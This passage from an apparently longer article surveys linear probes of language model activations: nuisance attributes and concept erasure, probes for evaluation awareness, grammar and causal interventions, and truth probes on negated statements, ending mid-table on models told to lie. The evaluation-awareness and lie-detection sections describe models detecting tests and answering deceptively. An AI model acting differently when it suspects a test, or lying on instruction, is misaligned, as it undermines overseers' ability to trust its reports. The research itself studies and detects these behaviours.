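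For the difference of class means, the result follows from a short calculation. If half of the examples have each attribute, N is present in a share p of those with the target and 1 − p of those without it. The difference in means is therefore

w = u + (2p − 1)v.

An edit to N changes the readout by w·v and an edit to T changes it by w·u. Writing k for 2p − 1,

CF_N = (w·v)/(w·u) = (c + k)/(1 + kc).

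Without overlap, CF_N equals k, which is 0 for uncorrelated data and 0.8 for 90% agreement. The values for Klein's standard extractors rose from about 0 to about 0.75. With overlap but uncorrelated data, CF_N equals the cosine c, so balancing the training set does not remove the effect of overlap on a difference of means. With both overlap and correlation, for example c = 0.7 and p = 0.9, CF_N is 0.96, and the readout barely separates the nuisance from the target.

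Overlap matters in real models, where Klein found cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between target and nuisance directions. Food and service sentiment, for instance, could plausibly share a component for praise in general. But logistic and least-squares probes can cancel an overlapping nuisance, as the readout at 84° did, and whether they do so depends on the noise. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every component and the training data are uncorrelated, a least-squares probe with plenty of data has

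CF_N = 4σ²c / (1 + 4σ² − c²).

For c = 0.7 this is 0.05 when σ is 0.1 and 0.62 when σ is 1. Cancelling the nuisance also removes some of the target's signal, so a probe that cancels it fully loses accuracy when the activations are noisy. This fits Klein's results, in which even the logistic probes inherited the overlap on noisy artificial data but inherited far less of it on the restaurant reviews, where the target is much easier to read.

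Overlap barely affected accuracy. As the cosine increased in the artificial data with uncorrelated attributes, the CF_N of the standard extractors rose by 0.83 to 0.87, but their AUROC changed by at most 0.03. The effect of correlated data has been known for longer. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) fitted probes for a concept that was absent from the representation. Accuracy was about 50%, as it should be, when the concept was uncorrelated with the main task, but it rose with the correlation because the probe used the main-task feature instead.

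### Remedies and their costs

Extractors worked best when trained on uncorrelated data (50% agreement). With this data, the near-best extractors for biographies and Amazon reviews had a CF_N within 0.08 of zero in both models. On the restaurant reviews, Gemma's near-best extractors stayed within 0.10 of zero, but some of Qwen's reached 0.28. These are averages, so an extractor's output can still change on individual texts. For Qwen on the restaurant reviews, the median CF_N was 0.07, but it was 0.25 when Klein ignored the sign of each change, so shifts in opposite directions were cancelling out.

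Finding data for this remedy can be difficult, because a balanced set needs as many examples of the rare combinations as of the common ones. In the test split of De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies, for example, only 14.6% of the surgeons are women. The best AUROC on the restaurant reviews with Qwen also fell from 0.966 to 0.924. Some of that drop is probably not a real loss, because using the nuisance attribute raises a probe's score on correlated texts.

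A developer who has only correlated training data can still choose among probes more carefully. Klein compared two ways of choosing an extractor, by highest AUROC on development data and by best performance on conflicting cases. He then added another candidate, a probe fitted after removing the nuisance's linear information from the activations. The table gives the CF_N of the chosen extractor for Qwen with 90% agreement.

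| Setting | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen on conflicting cases | Chosen on conflicting cases, with the erased probe as a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Amazon, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Amazon, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

These choices lowered AUROC by at most 0.012. Selecting by lowest leakage gave similar results on the restaurant reviews. The methods here do not help against a nuisance that nobody has thought of, because they all need labels for it.

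Erasing one attribute removes more of another when their directions overlap. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), projecting out v leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the squared length of u, where c is the cosine between them. That is 58% for a cosine of 0.65 and 31% for a cosine of 0.83. A slanted projection can remove v and keep u whole, but it has to stretch what remains, including the noise, by up to 1/√(1 − c²), or 1.8 times at a cosine of 0.83. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses the slanted projection that distorts the activations least while removing the unwanted concept and keeping the activations' covariance with the main task. On the biographies, this method tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier ones when occupation and gender were strongly correlated. If the two attributes are dependent in the data, though, preserving one may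 also preserve information about the other.

In Klein's four settings, the erased probe's AUROC was at most 0.009 lower than the ordinary logistic probe's. In a fifth setting, on toxic comments, it was 0.04 to 0.05 lower. The nuisance attribute there was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The near-best toxicity probes were worse than chance on conflicting cases, tending to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. This would be a serious fault in a content filter.

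### Edits that change more than intended

Klein left the toxicity results out of his main comparison because the judges rejected most of the edits. He had swapped the group named in each comment for another, such as "Christian" for "Muslim". Changing the group often changes the claim, as in a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple.

Less obvious versions of this problem affect the main settings. Crowdworkers often changed a lot of text when they rewrote restaurant reviews, and the judges found a major unrelated change in meaning in 22% to 32% of the nuisance edits. Including every edit raises the range of CF_N for near-best Qwen extractors from 0.46–0.89 to 0.61–1.15. Some of the apparent sensitivity to the nuisance was therefore a response to other changes, and the filter may not have caught all of them. The placebo edits can't account for this because a synonym swap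 is a much smaller change than a human rewrite. The choice of filter hardly altered the ranking of extractors, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

The judges make mistakes. Klein checked them against the crowdworkers' labels on 529 restaurant pairs. Of the pairs that both judges accepted, 94% were correct, compared with 83% of all pairs, but the judges also rejected half of the correct edits. When he planted errors in edits they had accepted, both judges accepted at most 8% of the reversed opinions, but 16% to 18% of the changes in the strength of an opinion.

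Changes in sentiment strength are a particular concern for negation, because adding a negating word often means replacing a strong word with a weaker phrase. One edit turned "one-of-a-kind" into "not ordinary". A probe that tracks sentiment perfectly should respond to an edit like that, so the small CF_N values for negation are hard to interpret. Two other language models reviewed a sample of accepted edits and judged 24% to 28% of the added negations to be wrong in some way. No human has yet checked the Amazon or biography edits.

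The gender edits have the opposite weakness of changing too little. After deleting first names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender with up to 68% accuracy when the classes were balanced. A probe could therefore ignore pronouns, have a CF_N of zero, and still respond to subtler signs of gender. Leakage would detect that response, but it would also detect real differences in the work that men and women in an occupation describe. De-Arteaga and colleagues made a similar point about their own swaps, which changed 5% to 12% of their classifiers' predictions. Such a swap shows what a classifier would predict if the text used the other gender's words, which may differ from what it would predict for a person of the other gender.

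Klein's evidence also comes from only two models, both small by current standards. But when he read Qwen's activations at the last token instead of averaging them over the text, near-best extractors still differed widely, with CF_N ranging from 0.10 to 0.74 on the biographies.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

The same confusion affects probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real user requests, which also differ in layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, had a language model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions, for example with four answer options. A standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect,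 so the probe was responding to the format and not to formal language.

Training on data that crossed format with context cut the error to 7.2%, which agrees with Klein's results for uncorrelated data. The evidence that the new probe tracks evaluation is weaker, because Devbunova's examples of conversational evaluations were all opening lines from one dialogue dataset, so a probe could classify them correctly by recognising that dataset.

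Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built a new probe for each prompt wording, whereas Klein edited the input to a fixed probe. The standard method takes the difference of means between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that present a task as ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, all with identical task text. Each pair gave a direction, which Noël scored on the same 400 test items by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer.

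Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending only on the wording. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and both results fall within this range. Four models are a small sample for a correlation, but the sign also depended on the wording in two other model families. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

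Directions built from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions built from one wording and different tasks. Their scores also differed, which matters because two readouts can agree despite a low cosine, as the filters and patterns of brain imaging showed. Even a high score would have been weak evidence, because a classifier that only counted words separated the test items with an AUROC of 0.993, so a direction could do well by responding to vocabulary. Noël estimates that comparing models would take about nine wordings if the real differences between them are as large as the published ones, and more if they are smaller.

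### Predicting the effect of an edit

Researchers can also use input edits to test whether reading activations helps predict what a model will do. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellows programme, introduces CHIVE, a system in which an AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a model and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

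Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a description of an edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. Some predictors could also use a tool that reads the model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words) and a sparse autoencoder; none was a linear probe.

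No tool helped the predictor. On 1,294 edits for Gemma, it reached an AUROC of 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output described the feature as causing the behaviour for only 3 of 479 effective edits. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default value elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that value removed the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of one.

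The result does not apply directly to linear probes, which measure one property chosen in advance. A probe might do better if that property caused the behaviour, but its readout would still not connect the two. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them, since changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself. They advise treating causal claims based on such readings as suggestive, and checking them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations.

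## Grammar: sentence pairs that differ in one word or structure

Klein's edits to reviews often changed more than he intended, but grammar allows smaller edits with clearer consequences. A minimal pair is two pieces of text that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". For a probe that predicts whether the subject is plural, changing "author" to "authors" is a target edit, and changing "senators" to "senator" is a nuisance edit. Under English grammar, the next verb should change from "is" to "are" after the target edit and stay the same after the nuisance edit. An experimenter can therefore check whether the probe's readout and the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" respond to the same edit in the same way.

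The benchmark BLiMP uses pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, and each set covers a single contrast. One set contains the pair "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and "The guests who conceal every waiter donates", where the singular noun "waiter" just before the verb may mislead a model. The model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

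### Parse probes and the choice of sentence

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* whether models do better on BLiMP when probes can recover more grammatical structure from their activations. They tested 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Llama. The structure was the dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In the example above, one link joins "guests" to "donate".

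Their main probe, the structural probe, predicts how many links separate two words in the tree. It multiplies the activations of the two words by a matrix B and takes the squared distance between the results:

predicted distance = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Each row of B acts like the weight vector of a linear probe, so the prediction combines 256 linear readouts. The parse is the tree that connects the words with the smallest total predicted distance, and the probe's score is the share of true links that this parse includes. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a variant of this probe with a constrained matrix, and a different probe that predicts which word each word depends on.

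None of the three probes' scores significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy across the 32 models. The structural probe came closest, but it explained only about 5% of the variance (p = 0.12). Overall accuracy ranged only from roughly 78% to 86%, which left little variation to predict. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, the structural probe and its variant significantly predicted accuracy only on agreement between words like "herself" and their antecedents, where they explained 27% and 36% of the variance. Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to recover distances between static word vectors, not sentence structure, explained 30% of the variance in accuracy on irregular word forms.

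A score for the whole tree includes many edges that are irrelevant to the choice between two sentences, so Agarwal and colleagues checked a single critical edge for each of four difficult paradigms. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", this is the edge between "prints" and "aggravate", because the verb has to agree with its subject. In "Marcus had remembered who some lady disliked", it is the edge between "who" and "disliked". The ungrammatical version of that sentence has "that" instead of "who".

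They dropped sentences in which the standard parse does not link the subject to the word that agrees with it. In "The plays about art have alarmed Mitchell", for example, the parse links "plays" to "alarmed" rather than to "have", the word that agrees with it. This left 236 and 345 pairs in the two subject–verb paradigms, and a similar filter left 972 and 885 in the other two.

For each pair, the structural probe succeeded if it recovered the edge, and the model succeeded if it preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four paradigms, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. The rate would be similar if the two outcomes were unrelated. For example, if the probe succeeds on 60% of pairs and the model on 70%, independent outcomes would match on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of pairs.

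Agarwal and colleagues also compared the whole-tree scores of sentences from pairs a model got right with those from pairs it got wrong. In 59 of the 67 paradigms, fewer than five models had significantly higher scores on the pairs they got right. The paper describes this as substantial overlap between the distributions in over 85% of paradigms. But the test could easily miss a modest difference, because when a model gets 97% of a paradigm right, the other group has only 30 sentences.

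### Why the parse may not predict the preference

The results show that a parse probe's score is a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar. Agarwal and colleagues argue that their negative result also preempts the question of whether models use the structure that probes recover, but a model could use that structure and still produce these results.

One reason is that a model can choose the right verb without parsing the sentence. In all the subject–verb examples above, the subject is the first noun, so the model could simply make the verb agree with the first noun. A model can also encode the critical edge and still choose the wrong verb, because the edge identifies the subject but not whether it is singular or plural.

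The two sentences in a pair may also share the structure the probe measures. Changing "donate" to "donates" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves "guests" as the intended subject, so a good parse probe should recover the same tree from both versions. Agarwal and colleagues applied the probe only to the grammatical sentence, so they did not test whether its readout tracks the structure under the edit.

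The probe and the preference also rely on different activations. A left-to-right model such as Llama computes the probability of "donate" from the activation at the previous word, "waiter". The probe recovers the link from "guests" to "donate" using the activation at "donate", which the model computes only after the verb is in the text. For models such as RoBERTa, which process the whole sentence at once, the experimenters hid each word in turn to obtain its probability, but applied the probe to sentences with no words hidden.

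### Editing the activation instead of the sentence

Earlier experiments tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe reads, by keeping the sentence fixed and editing its activations. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences with two valid parse trees. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog (blank) falling", the missing verb is "was" if the woman saw the boy while the dog fell, and "were" if she saw both of them falling. For each of 243 such sentences, they took the activations from one layer of BERT and adjusted them by gradient descent until a probe's output matched one of the two trees. They then ran the remaining layers on the edited activations and compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

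When edits at layers 4 to 21 of 25 used a probe that predicts distances between words, the plural tree raised the probability of a plural verb more than the singular tree did. This probe had three layers, so it was not linear. A linear distance probe also worked, but less well. Another linear probe, which predicts each word's depth in the tree, was also accurate, but edits that changed its readout had no consistent effect on the verb. A probe's accuracy therefore did not indicate whether it could be used to change the model's output.

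The results also differed between models. Tucker and colleagues tested a version of BERT trained to answer questions, again using ambiguous sentences. In one, "smart women and rich men who were desperate" bribed a judge, and the model had to identify who was desperate, which could be both groups or only the men. Probes again recovered syntax accurately, and they read the intended trees from the edited activations, but the model's answers did not consistently match those trees. This is only weak evidence that the model does not use syntax. Gradient descent can alter the probe's output through changes that have no effect on later layers, and the model may use another encoding of the same structure.

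### Moving a verb into a relative clause

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) used a more controlled edit called AlterRep. In "The skater that the officers love (blank) happy", the right verb is "is", because the blank lies outside the relative clause "that the officers love" and its subject is "skater". A model that encoded the blank as inside the clause should make the verb agree with "officers" and prefer "are". The experiment edited the activation at the blank to flip only whether it encoded the blank as inside or outside the clause.

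To find where BERT encodes whether a word is inside a relative clause, Ravfogel and colleagues generated 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause, along with matching sentences that had none. "Book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so a classifier could not succeed just by recognising words. They put every verb in the past tense, which rarely shows number, to keep the classifiers from learning singular and plural instead.

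They then used iterative nullspace projection, which fits one linear classifier after another, to obtain eight perpendicular directions. Write these as unit vectors w₁ to w₈, and let h₀ be the activation with its components along all eight removed. The two edited activations are

inside: h₀ + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

outside: h₀ − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ.

The absolute values give all eight components the same sign, so every classifier gives the same answer. With α = 1, the edit would only flip the components that had the opposite sign. Ravfogel and colleagues set α to 4, which also makes each component four times as large. They inserted the edited activation at one layer at a time, ran the remaining layers, and measured the wrong verb's share of the total probability of "is" and "are".

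Before any edit, BERT-base gave the wrong verb a probability of 8% when the two nouns differed in number. The "inside" edit raised this by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, but the probability was already low. On sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the "outside" edit lowered the error by up to 16 points. Only edits in the middle layers, 5 to 8, had the predicted effects. In BERT-large, the corresponding layers were 12 to 17 of 24.

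The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits in random subspaces of the same size did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT encodes the types in partly the same way. Together, these results are good evidence that BERT uses the property to choose the verb.

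The first classifier was more than 90% accurate at every layer above the word embeddings, so its accuracy did not show which layers mattered. The lack of an effect at other layers is harder to interpret, because later layers can recompute the property from the other words after an early edit, and by the last layers the choice of verb may already be fixed. The size of the effect also depends on α. At α = 8, the "inside" edit raised the error somewhat even on sentences without a relative clause.

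### Probe directions and trained directions

A probe's weight vector is one of several directions that can be edited. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia language models. Each pair consists of two grammatical texts that call for different next words, for example because one has "author" where the other has "authors". They performed an interchange along each direction and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the next word that suited the other text. The effect is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, so 0 means no effect and 3.4 means the odds shift by a factor of about 30. They took the effect at the most effective word position in each layer and averaged over layers.

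Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction for this test, adjusting it until the interchange makes the other text's next word as probable as possible. The other methods, including logistic probes and differences of class means, do not use the model's output. The table gives results for Pythia-6.9B and, for comparison, the effect of replacing the entire activation.

| Example | Probe | DAS | Entire activation |
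|---|---|---|---|
| "The guard/guards that hated the manager" → "is/are" | 4.42 | 5.23 | 4.68 |
| "No/The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown" → "any/some" | 3.73 | 10.46 | 4.03 |
| "The infant who was brought/brought the sandwich from the kitchen" → "by" or a full stop | 2.86 | 16.98 | 4.56 |
| Average over 29 tasks | 3.42 | 9.95 | 4.20 |

The probe's direction had about four-fifths of the effect of the entire activation on average, and 94% in the example with "guard" and "guards". DAS had more than twice the effect of the entire activation. This suggests DAS does more than transfer the grammatical feature from one text to the other, since the entire activation already includes that feature.

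A direction trained on interventions can exaggerate how much the network uses a feature. Arora and colleagues checked for this by training DAS to make the model produce "dog" or "give" instead of the grammatical next words. DAS partly succeeded, and it found effects even in a model with random initial weights. After they subtracted each method's effect on these arbitrary words, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe scored 3.79. The probe's score rose because its effect on the arbitrary words was negative.

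The results also fit the distinction between filters and patterns. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference of means for noise, had an average effect of only 0.27 in the same model, although 400 training examples were probably too few to estimate the noise well. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, the probe's effect rose from 1.72 without a penalty on its weights to 2.70 with a strong one. Arora and colleagues leave the reason open, but a strong penalty probably turns the weights towards the difference of means, so they do less to cancel noise.

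The best place to intervene changed from layer to layer. In Pythia-1B, the effect of "No" in the consultant example was strongest at "that" in early layers, then at the auxiliary verb, and finally at the main verb. A probe that always reads the same word could therefore miss the feature in the layers where the model stores it elsewhere.

### From the model's output to the probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, reversed the usual procedure. They edited activations along a direction taken from the model's output and then checked how probes responded. At the last layer, a model's score for each possible next word is itself a linear readout. To change a subject from singular to plural, they moved the activation along

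d = w_are − w_is,

where w_are and w_is are the model's own weight vectors for the two verbs. For a given size of edit, no other direction raises the score for "are" relative to "is" by more. A large enough edit is therefore certain to change the model's preference between the two verbs, so Khorasani and colleagues judged success by separately trained probes instead.

On Wikipedia sentences with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a probe for the subject's number gave the new value an average probability of 94% after the edit. A second probe, for the number of another noun near the verb, scored 0.81 for stability, where 1 means no change. Its output should not have changed. With AlterRep, the first probe gave the new value an average probability of 95%, but the second probe's stability score was only 0.65.

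The probe for subject number and the model's preference for a verb moved together at the last layer. This is a weak test of how closely they align, because the edit was large. Khorasani and colleagues took 30 steps of size 1, and at the last layer every step adds the same vector d, for a total change of 30d. This changes the readout of a linear probe with weights w by 30(w·d), which can be enough to flip it even when w and d are far from parallel. A more informative test would move along d only as far as changing "author" to "authors" in the text does, then measure how much of the probe's normal response to that word change it reproduces.

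## Truth probes: negated statements and instructions to lie

A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true from the activations a language model computes while reading it. Adding "not" to "The city of Paris is in France" makes the statement false, so the readout should reverse. But the edit also changes the statement's polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. Two other edits to the original statement change truth and polarity separately. Replacing "France" with "Australia" makes the statement false but leaves it affirmative, so it is a target edit. Replacing "in France" with "not in Australia" changes the polarity but leaves the statement true, so it is a nuisance edit.

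### Probes that failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe. They ran statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics through LLaMA-30B and trained a small network with hidden layers to predict from the model's activations whether each statement was true. On scientific facts, a topic it had not seen in training, the probe was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on which LLaMA layer it used. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was right only 37% to 41% of the time.

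Guessing would score about 50%. A readout that ignored "not" would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original, which is about 18% of the time. The observed accuracy is between these figures, consistent with a readout that reversed for about a third of statements when "not" was added. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

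They concluded that the probes had learned a property that coincides with truth in the training data. One candidate is "true and contains no negation", which affirmative statements alone cannot distinguish from "true". Others are "commonly believed" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". Ruling these out would require statements such as false ones that are commonly believed and true ones that are socially unacceptable to assert.

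Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It takes pairs of a statement and its negation and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to 1, with one of them close to 0:

minimise Σ [(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²].

A probe can satisfy this perfectly by outputting 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and accuracy was 55%. The researchers had tried to prevent this outcome by rescaling the activations so that both groups had the same mean and spread. A linear readout has the same average in both groups when their means are equal, but these probes had a hidden layer and could use other differences between the groups.

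### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their approximation of the activation is

h ≈ μ + τt_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones.

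In a training set with only affirmative statements, p is always 1, so the difference between true and false activations points along t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular unit vectors and each activation is measured from its mean μ, a probe with weights t_G + t_P gives the following readouts.

| Statement | Truth (τ) | Polarity (p) | Readout of t_G | Readout of t_P | Readout of t_G + t_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
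| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Negating the true statement moves the combined readout from 2 to 0, not −2, while the readout of t_G alone moves from 1 to −1. Both negated statements score 0, so the combined readout can't distinguish them.

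The carried share differs between edits. Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" makes the statement false and lowers the readout by 2, and t_G carries the whole drop. Changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is not in Australia" also lowers the readout by 2, but the statement stays true and t_P carries the whole drop. An experimenter who tried only the first edit might conclude that the probe tracks truth, but only weakly.

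The t_P column is 1 for both statements about France and −1 for both about Australia, so it gives the truth of each statement with any "not" removed. A probe that reads only t_P is right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one.

Bürger and colleagues tested the account on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the activation at the full stop that ends each statement. They fitted both directions by least squares on five of six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and tested them on the sixth. The results matched the predictions in the table. t_G was accurate on both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P was accurate on affirmative statements but had close to zero accuracy on negated ones. The same structure appeared in Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B.

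True and false statements about cities remained linearly separable after the researchers removed both t_G and t_P, probably because some features correlate with truth only within one topic. Numerical comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separated along t_G but not t_P.

A practical detector has to classify statements without being given their mean μ. Bürger and colleagues' method, TTPD, therefore combines the readout of t_G with a polarity readout to correct for the different averages of affirmative and negated statements. In the first version of the paper, TTPD was about as accurate on new topics as logistic regression trained on both polarities (93.9% against 94.5%). It did better on statements joined by "and" or "or" (75.1% against 70.2%) and on replies from role-play scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie (95% against 79%). The role-play result comes from only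 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies.

The estimates of t_G are patterns rather than filters because they come from average differences between true and false statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes one average difference for affirmative statements and one for negated statements. Their sum gives t_G, and the first minus the second gives t_P. In its tests on small language models, a single training-free truth axis had an AUROC of 0.938, while a logistic probe on the same activations reached 0.989.

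*Social Priors* (2026) applied the estimator of Bürger and colleagues to a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The resulting t_G had an AUROC of 1.0 among affirmative statements and among negated ones. Without refitting, it had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 in 15 models, each tested on 200 new statements. At a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, however, it detected a median of only half of the positive cases.

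### From the underlying claim to the whole statement

The failure on negated statements depends on the layer. Suppose t_G and t_P are still perpendicular but have lengths g and q. The probe trained on affirmative statements then outputs

τg² + τpq².

The gap between true and false statements is 2(g² + q²) for affirmative statements and 2(g² − q²) for negated ones. A probe at a layer where t_P is longer will therefore score false negated statements higher than true ones.

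In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement.

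At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations and t_G for about 10%. Since these shares are proportional to q² and g², the formula predicts that the gap for negated statements is −58% of the gap for affirmative ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about 33%, so the predicted gap is zero. In later layers, t_G's share grew and t_P's shrank. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

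They also write that the early probes mainly capture polarity. But the training statements were all affirmative, so a probe that read only polarity would score at chance on them. The early probes more likely read the truth of the underlying claim. The model may recall in early layers that Paris is in France and take account of "not" in later ones. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, so this does not fully explain their result, but they also studied an older model and read a different token.

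Schouten and Bloem found separate directions in Llama-2-7B for the truth of the underlying claim and for polarity (whether the statement contains "not"). For each city they wrote four statements, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". They then looked for directions along which the differences between these statements' activations varied much more than the individual activations did. The first direction separated statements by whether they were true, the second by whether the underlying claim was true, and the third by polarity. The match with these attributes is more informative than the fact that the directions were perpendicular, because the method always returns perpendicular directions.

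*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that linear probes could also read polarity in other models, with perfect accuracy in middle layers, and that probes trained in one language usually worked in others. But a linear probe cannot compute a statement's truth from separate readouts of its polarity and the underlying claim's truth. If both are coded as 1 or −1, the statement's truth is their product, and no weighted sum has the right sign in all four cases. A linear probe therefore works for both polarities only if the network has already combined polarity with the claim's truth.

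Schouten and Bloem's method can also reveal when a set of text pairs fails to isolate truth. In a set of cause-and-effect questions, the two possible answers often differed in sentiment as well as plausibility. For "The host served dinner to his guests", one answer was that the guests were gracious and the other was that they went hungry. The leading direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant events and predicted the right answer about as well as chance, while the second direction reached 70% accuracy.

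### Replacing "not" with a meaningless word

An experimenter can check whether a probe responds to the meaning of "not" or only to an extra word. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, did this in 16 models with pairs of harmful and safe statements. They followed each statement once with "Yes" and once with "No" and used CCS to give each of the four texts a score between 0 and 1. Write a and b for the safe statement's scores with "Yes" and "No", and c and d for the harmful statement's. Their contradiction index is

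ac + bd,

which is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Their other measure, polar consistency, compares accepting the safe statement with rejecting the harmful one:

±½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²].

The sign is negative if the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements. For scores of 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89, the contradiction index is 0.17 and polar consistency is 0.001, both close to ideal.

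Sadiekh and colleagues compared two sets of statement pairs in the larger models. One set contained only pairs made by adding or removing "not", and the other also included rephrased pairs, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Polar consistency differed by 0.030 on average between the sets, and the contradiction index by 0.073. When they replaced "not" with "ttt", the differences were 0.274 and 0.322. About half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones contained "not", so a probe could not separate the two groups just by detecting the word.

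This is good evidence that the readouts depend on what "not" means, at least in the layers where the probes worked. It does not establish that they track truth, because the safe statements also tend to be more socially acceptable. The two measures also hardly distinguish a probe that accepts the safe statements from one that accepts the harmful ones, because swapping the two statements' scores leaves both measures unchanged.

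### Telling the model to lie

An instruction to lie leaves a statement's truth unchanged but should change the model's answer, so it is a nuisance edit for a truth probe and a target edit for a probe that predicts the answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to assess statements by answering only "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest, another gave no instruction about honesty, and a third told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. The table gives the percentage of answers that were factually correct.

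| Model | Affirmative, told to be honest | Affirmative, told to lie | Negated, told to be honest | Negated, told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
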